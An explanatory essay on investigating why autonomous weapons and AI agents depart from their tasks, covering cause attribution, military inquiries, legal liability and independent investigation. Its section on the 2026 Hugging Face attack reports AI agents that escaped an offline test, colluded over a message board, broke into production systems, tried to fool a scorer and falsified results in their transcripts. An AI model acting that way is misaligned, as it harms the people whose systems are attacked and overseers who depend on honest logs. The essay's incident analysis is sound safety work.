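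A list of explanations may also be incomplete. Suppose the team reserves 10% at the start for causes nobody has thought of, and gives them a 0.9 chance of passing each of the first two tests. These unknown causes end at 23%, and the learned goal at 10%. Investigators who forget this category will assign its probability to whichever explanation is hardest to rule out, often the learned goal.

A test that nobody could run is different from a negative result. If the drone sinks with its log and its model, the probabilities stay at their starting values. The correct finding is then "cause not established", even if every test the team could run found no fault.

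### Several causes at once

Bayes' rule, as used above, assumes that only one explanation is true, but several may be true together. To find joint causes, investigators can use the but-for test from law, under which a factor is a but-for cause if the departure wouldn't have happened without it.

In the earlier example, jamming sent a drone over a border towards an outdated home base. The jamming, the lost-link routine and the home-base setting were each a but-for cause, meaning that the drone would have stayed inside its area if any one of them had been absent. Investigators should explain how they know this for each cause, and say who could have changed it. They shouldn't call the departure "one third jamming", because removing the jamming would have prevented all of it.

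The but-for test fails when either of two causes would be enough alone. Suppose the mission file contains a wrong coordinate across the border, and the policy has also learned to follow trucks, one of which is heading across the border too. If investigators correct the coordinate, the drone follows the truck across. If they remove the truck, it flies to the coordinate. By the but-for test, neither caused the departure. The fourth test in the worked case would wrongly rule out the order in the same way, since the departure would persist after the order was corrected. Removing the suspected causes together, as in the test of the order and the weather bulletin, avoids this mistake. Some lawyers ask in such cases whether a factor was a necessary part of any set of conditions that was enough to produce the result.

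A backup cause can also mislead investigators. Suppose false satellite signals led a drone over the border at 14:05, but without them a low-battery routine would have taken it over the same border at 14:20. The false signals still caused the crossing that took place. Describing the event precisely helps show this, because without the signals the drone would still have crossed that afternoon, but not at 14:05 heading east.

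The test can also count too many factors as causes. The drone would not have departed from its mission if the military had never decided to buy it, but nobody learns anything from that. An inquiry can limit its list to factors that were abnormal or that someone could reasonably have changed.

Many causes only make a departure more or less likely. If an agent departs in 80% of replays with a certain bulletin and in 30% without it, nobody can be certain whether the bulletin caused the departure in the actual mission. If the bulletin never prevents a departure, it accounts for 50 of every 80 departures that occur with it, or about 63%. The report should give both rates so readers can see how the 63% was calculated.

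### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows that an inquiry can learn much about who acted while the reason stays in dispute. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion. The company didn't know which model powered the agents, but suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download.

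Both guesses were wrong. On 20 July OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, most of which ran on a research model it had never intended to release. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a specific weakness in a program. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, got online and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems.

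In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They attribute about 95% of the agents to the research model and 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody now disputes who acted, and Lemieux and Abouzeid rate confidence in the attribution as high. They rate confidence in the cause as medium and "contested".

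### Three readings of the motive

Hugging Face concluded that the agents broke in to steal the test solutions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which calls the intrusion "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". The company had recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a related test.

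Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents had found a way to produce correct flags without solving the tasks within hours of setting up their message board. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flags. They hoped that records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would help them fool the scorer.

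OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes both motives. It names cheating by looking up solutions online as a primary driver, but it also reports that most agents already had the correct flag and that many carried on because of what they believed about the scorer. OpenAI calls this "a failed metagame" because its version of the scorer checked only the flag, so these agents could have passed by submitting it, without attacking anyone.

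The order of events favours the second reading for most agents. They could produce flags by 9 July, and the main attack began on 11 July, so an agent that only wanted an answer had little reason to take part. The five datasets don't favour either reading, because a record of someone else's test run might contain both solutions and clues about scoring. Some agents may not have had a flag, though, and Hugging Face's reading could still be right for them.

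A counterfactual test could provide better evidence. Investigators could tell the agents that the scorer checks only the flag, then repeat the original test in a sealed simulation. Submitting their flags and stopping would support the reading of Wijk and colleagues, while continuing to look for solutions would support Hugging Face's. But Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. As a sensible precaution, OpenAI had stopped all use of the model on 25 July and locked its weights away. The weights still exist, so someone could run the counterfactual test later.

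Some of the agents' motives don't fit neatly into any of these explanations. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, these agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that at least one agent refused and called the attack clearly unethical.

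It is unclear how much the agents valued the group's success for its own sake. Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, which looks like a goal of helping the group at their own expense. But several of these agents believed they had already lost their chance of passing, because the scorer would see that they had obtained the flag improperly. Another agent, which had first proposed one kind of experiment, dropped its own attempt when it judged the risk to its task too great.

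In all three readings, most agents were pursuing a passing score, a proxy for the assigned task of exploiting the specified weakness. None of the readings involves a goal unrelated to the test. But they call for different fixes. If the agents were trying to get answers, a company can keep the answers out of reach. If they were trying to fool a scorer they had misunderstood, explaining the scoring might have prevented this attack, but the agents would also have learned that their improper flags would pass.

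### What METR and Redwood had to work with

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1.2 million entries from the message board, mostly fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one).

The researchers' sample improved over time. OpenAI had found the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so that set couldn't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked. Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the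 board's activity, although many transcripts were missing small pieces.

The three investigators could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them. They noticed some errors late. Until the third visit, they thought that a word in many messages referred to a phase of a project, when it was the name of a leading agent.

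GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, in that it was one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they worry that its summaries were too charitable. They didn't notice it lying but weren't confident that they would have. This is another case of the problem of shared weaknesses, because if one model's summaries are biased, findings about motive, deception and cooperation may all be biased in the same direction, however many transcripts the model reads.

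A second team could give a random sample of transcripts to a model from another developer and compare its conclusions. Hugging Face had already used one such model, GLM-5.2, for its own analysis because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands.

The transcripts aren't entirely reliable either. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, agents had replaced the true result of some action with a false one. That figure is the share of transcripts with at least one known alteration, so the share of altered results is much smaller. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious trials. Subtler ones would be harder to notice, so 7% is a minimum.

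OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. The false results that Wijk and colleagues found were in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. Both can be true if the monitors read a separate record, and an inquiry would have to compare the two records to find out.

The alterations damage the evidence about what the agents did more than the evidence about why they did it. In the cases the investigators saw, agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer and showed no sign of trying to change their reasoning text, which is the main source for their motives. But reasoning text can also be unreliable, as Anthropic's revised diagnosis of its hacking incidents showed.

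If a drone's flight policy writes no reasoning, an investigator would have a record of its actions but no stated reasons for them, as Hugging Face did with the agents. From that record, Hugging Face reached a plausible explanation that probably doesn't fit most of the agents. The investigator would need replays to test a similar conclusion about the drone.

### What would have prevented the attack

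The but-for test can help here even though the motive is disputed. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own work.

The evidence about the tasks is strong but indirect. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Running the evaluation with only the other 700 tasks would show whether the attack depended on the unsolved ones.

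At least one example suggests that the messages played a part. An agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline, and it proceeded. Replays without that message would show how often the agent would have continued anyway.

OpenAI tested one change directly, using an evaluation it built to measure how often a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. When the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that customers get, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. Most such break-ins therefore probably wouldn't have happened without the bare test set-up. But OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and it changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The model's tendency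 to break in was also a necessary cause.

People also had chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but an alert would have prevented the attack only if someone had then stopped the test. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, an alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were already using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

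## Who investigates, and what each party has reason to claim

The parties with the best evidence about a departure often have a stake in the findings. The armed force has the mission file and the flight logs, and the manufacturer has the training records, but either may turn out to be responsible. If the weapon crossed a border, a foreign government may hold the wreckage and have its own reasons to prefer one explanation.

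### How a US military inquiry runs

After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force normally holds two inquiries. A safety board starts first, and its only purpose is to prevent another accident. Its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force may not use the resulting statements to discipline anyone. An operator who typed the wrong coordinate therefore has less reason to hide it. The confidential statements and the board's conclusions stay inside the military.

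The safety board passes factual material, such as flight data and maintenance logs, to a separate accident board. That board interviews witnesses again, without promising confidentiality, and writes the public report, which leaves out any classified details. The accident board's president gives an opinion on the cause, but federal law bars that opinion as evidence in a lawsuit over the accident.

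After a pilot injured in an ejection sued the makers of his ejection equipment, the manufacturers requested the confidential statements that witnesses had given to safety investigators. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act didn't require the Air Force to release the statements.

This arrangement may work less well for a trained policy. Safety investigators can also promise confidentiality to a manufacturer's engineers, who are often the only people able to explain how the policy was trained. Suppose an engineer admits in confidence that every vehicle in the simulator stood at the end of a road. The safety board can recommend retraining, but the accident board would have to find the flaw itself in the simulator files. If it didn't, the public report might mention only a software error.

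Under the more-likely-than-not standard from the Reaper cases, a board could have named a learned goal as the cause after four tests in the worked case, when its probability was 59%. But a board that announced causes at 59% would be wrong about four times in ten, so its report should include the probability or at least the second most likely cause.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. This definition covers a drone that attacks a tractor by mistake, but not one that strays across a border and returns without firing. The directive excludes unarmed aircraft and cyber capabilities,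 so it wouldn't apply to a camera drone or a hacking agent.

The directive sets no procedure for investigating an unintended engagement. Most of its rules concern what must happen beforehand. A weapon must complete its engagements within the area and time its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator before continuing. Testing must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which is the closest the directive comes to mentioning learned goals. Its list of possible causes of failure, like the 2012 version's, does not include learned goals.

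These rules still help investigators because they create records. The military has to collect data after the initial operational tests, check that software changes haven't weakened critical safety features, and watch for changes in the surroundings that call for new tests. For the drone that followed a road out of its patrol area, investigators could check whether testers had ever placed a vehicle away from a road.

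Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, the department must show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is sensible, but it could hinder an inquiry, because a unit that reprogrammed a weapon straight after it broke off its mission could overwrite the model that investigators need.

The directive also gives some senior officials a stake in the outcome. Unless a weapon is exempt, three of them must approve it before formal development and three before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these approvals for urgent military need. If a weapon they approved had a learned goal that testing should have revealed, an inquiry might have to criticise them.

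The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public, so the January 2023 version is still the one to consult.

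The passage ordering the update calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" but doesn't mention accident inquiries. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill in Congress that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by law. That requirement concerns how people use a weapon and wouldn't clearly settle who investigates it afterwards.

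Changing what counts as a weapon system could make more difference. CSIS discusses treating a whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. In a chain like Scout AI's, the first wrong instruction may come from planning software on the ground. If the rules cover only the drone, the people responsible for that software may have no duty to test it or keep its records to the same standard.

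### What each party would rather find

| Party | Explanation it may prefer | Reason | Evidence it usually controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Operator error | A design fault could cost it contracts | Reward code, simulator, training data |
| Operator | A software fault | A mistake could end a career | Testimony about what happened at the console |
| State that launched the weapon | Hacking or an accident | A deliberate strike could bring retaliation | Mission file, orders, control-station logs |
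| State that the weapon hit | Intent | Intent strengthens its case for retaliation or compensation | Wreckage, radar tracks, local witnesses |

These preferences can reverse. Finland and the Baltic states support Ukraine, so they had little reason to want proof that Ukrainian drones had come down on their territory deliberately. Their findings need as much scrutiny as an accusation would.

A party's interest in an explanation affects how far its word can be trusted without other evidence, though the explanation may still be true. When General Atomics blamed its own autopilot for the YFQ-42A crash, the statement was more credible than one blaming somebody else's software would have been, because it went against the company's interest.

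Investigators can use the table to decide what to copy first. If only the manufacturer has the simulator files, and they could show a design fault, someone else should have a copy before the manufacturer learns which explanation looks most likely.

Several parties may find it useful to claim that the AI had its own goals. An operator can use the claim to deny making a mistake, and a government to deny giving an order. A manufacturer might even prefer it to admitting that its engineers wrote a bad reward function, if people take it to mean that nobody could have foreseen the behaviour. The claim may still be right, but it needs the same tests whoever makes it.

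### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya the year before, in which forces allied with the Tripoli government pursued troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that remotely flown combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

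Because of the "or" in this wording, a person may have been flying the drones in any particular attack. "Remotely engaged" also suggests a remote pilot more than an autonomous weapon. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do, not what any of them did. The panel didn't state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone.

Later accounts were less careful. *New Scientist* kept some of the uncertainty, reporting in its headline that drones "may have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time". Other headlines described a rogue drone that had hunted down a person without instructions. That reverses the panel's meaning, because a weapon programmed to attack without a radio link is following instructions when it does. Nothing in the panel's account suggests that a Kargu-2 departed from its task.

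STM's chief executive told *Nikkei Asia* in June 2021 that the drone couldn't select a target and attack unless an operator pressed a button. He knew the product, but his company had a reason to deny selling a weapon that selected people to kill. STM had advertised the drone's onboard image processing and machine learning. His statement and the panel's might both be true if the operator presses the button once and the drone then finds a target by itself.

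The public record lacks what an inquiry would need to settle this, such as one drone's settings, its camera frames and the operator's commands. The evidence for autonomy is much weaker than in Zaporizhzhia, where Ukrainian officials had the onboard computer and described its code.

### Whether a learned goal excuses the state

A government might hope that blaming the AI would relieve it of responsibility. Pacholska (2022) argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that it wouldn't, because a commander still has to authorise the weapon's use in accordance with the laws of war.

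She imagines an automated weapon that guards a military base during a war. Villagers flee an attack at night, carrying machetes for protection, and run towards the base. The weapon identifies them as a threat. In one version, human sentries wrongly confirm that they look hostile, and the commander authorises fire. In the other, the weapon fires without human approval.

Pacholska finds that the main legal difficulty is older than AI. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake violates the rule against attacking civilians. Some think the rule concerns only what happened, while others think "directing" an attack at civilians requires some level of intent. She suggests treating a future weapon that could rewrite its own rules like an organ of the state, such as an army, so that the state would answer for its conduct.

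The law is even less settled when a machine's mistake starts the fighting. Legal scholars have analyzed hypothetical cases involving armed underwater drones that a state keeps at sea to respond to attacks.

In one scenario, drones mistake two foreign warships for attackers and sink them, although the ships were passing lawfully. Under strict liability, the state using the drones would have broken the law however careful it had been. Under a more widely supported standard, the question would be whether it acted in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. The state would then have to show that it had trained and tested the drones properly. The cause could be flawed training data or excessive sensitivity to threats, and the developers might never find out which.

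In another case, a rival state poisons the drones' training data, and the drones attack a third country's cruise ship and a naval base. If the rival poisoned the data before the drones' legal review and testing, the state that owns them would probably still be responsible, because reasonable tests should have revealed the problem. If the rival altered the drones after careful testing, the owner might claim force majeure, which covers events beyond a state's control that make it impossible to meet an obligation. A state can't use this defence if its own conduct helped cause the situation or if it had accepted the risk.

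Two states' drones might also provoke each other. One state's drones use sonar to examine the other's, which jam the sonar. The first group treats the jamming as hostile and fires warning shots. The second group treats the shots as an attack and sinks the first. Every drone behaves as its makers intended, so an investigator who examined only one side would find no fault. The likely cause is specification error on both sides, since neither set of rules allowed for meeting another machine.

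A proposed stricter standard, "abundance of caution", would require a state to have very high confidence in the system's performance before deploying it, and to test it against friendly hackers and competing AI systems. Such tests might well have exposed the escalation between the two groups of drones. Critics could reply that no government will hold its own weapons to a higher standard while an opponent ignores it.

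These rules give a state a legal reason to blame hacking rather than a goal the AI learned. A learned goal raises doubts about whether the state trained and tested the weapon properly, whereas tampering after the tests might excuse the state. Investigators can check part of a hacking claim by comparing the hash of the model that flew with the hash of the tested version.

### What to announce in the first hours

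Some decisions can't wait for a complete inquiry. A government whose ship has just sunk has to decide whether it is under attack, and a commander has to decide whether other drones with the same software can keep flying. Without any explanation, the government may assume it is under attack and the commander may assume the other drones are unsafe.

An early explanation can also be wrong. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. That day, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told reporters that the aircraft had been descending towards the ship outside the commercial air corridor. The ship's recordings later showed that it had been climbing inside the corridor. The chairman had repeated what people on the ship believed, before anyone had properly checked the data.

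Iran made a different mistake in January 2020, after its air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed 176 people. Officials blamed a technical failure and denied for three days that a missile was involved, then admitted it. That denial made Iran's later statements that the shooting was an accident harder to believe, even for people who thought an accident likely.

The safest early statement separates what happened from why. Within hours, a state can usually check the mission file and the control station's log. It could then announce that its drone crossed the border at 14:05, that it has found no order to cross, and that it doesn't yet know the cause. It might express high confidence that the drone was its own, but only moderate confidence that nobody ordered the crossing, since another station could have sent the command. Nobody can show on the first day that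 a learned goal caused the crossing, because the replays and retraining needed to test that take much longer.

The word "accident" alone should persuade the other government very little. Suppose it considers an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. If states claim an accident in 90% of real accidents and in 80% of deliberate attacks, the claim raises the probability of an accident only from 50% to 53%. Opening the control station's logs to neutral inspectors within a day could do much more. If states would do that after 60% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, the probability would rise to 86%. (These figures are invented.)

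Governments also need a way to contact each other about such incidents. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI, and the US announcement included a channel for AI incidents. It is unclear whether the channel would cover a weapon that broke off its mission.

### Letting outsiders in

Outside investigators have less reason to favour one party, but they depend on the parties for evidence. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wanted them to have complete transcripts or the original environments, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. Retraining without parts of the data would be better still.

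METR's proposed questions included whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggested publishing narrower findings sooner. This approach suits an inquiry into a weapon, which needs a provisional finding.

The investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this. Wijk and colleagues lacked access to the main model and could examine only the week that OpenAI had set as the scope, 7 to 13 July. METR (2026) lists several excluded subjects, including earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. An investigator looking for a learned goal would particularly want the training incidents, because they might show when the behaviour first appeared.

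Critics objected that investigators who rely on a company's permission can't be fully independent. OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the same people back. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI also let the investigators return twice after an initial two-day visit proved too short. This is good reason to trust the report's contents, but it doesn't answer the objection about scope. Some critics want a body with legal powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after civil accidents. That board doesn't normally investigate the armed forces' own aircraft, so a body with the same remit wouldn't cover most weapons.

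Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the organisations that deploy agents keep relevant information and give it to investigators on request. An armed force could do this for investigators with security clearances, who might publish their conclusions but not the underlying data. A statement like METR's about redactions would help readers judge such a report. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators had seen everything relevant, because outsiders couldn't tell if information had been secretly withheld.

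If an enemy has the wreckage, each side may lack the evidence to identify the cause on its own. The state where the drone fell may have the model and the last camera frames, and can run replays if the storage survived and wasn't encrypted. But it doesn't know what the drone was supposed to do, so it can't easily tell whether the drone departed from its mission or attacked as planned. The state that launched the drone has the order and the training records, but may have no log of the flight's final minutes.

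A neutral laboratory could combine the two sets of evidence. Until both sides agree to that, the launching state could publish a hash of its mission file and keep the file secret. If it later gave the file to the laboratory, a matching hash would show that nobody had changed the file since the hash was published. The state should add a long random number to the file before computing the hash, so that an opponent can't test a short list of possible coordinates against the published hash. The laboratory would still need the copy from the wreckage to prove that the drone carried this file.
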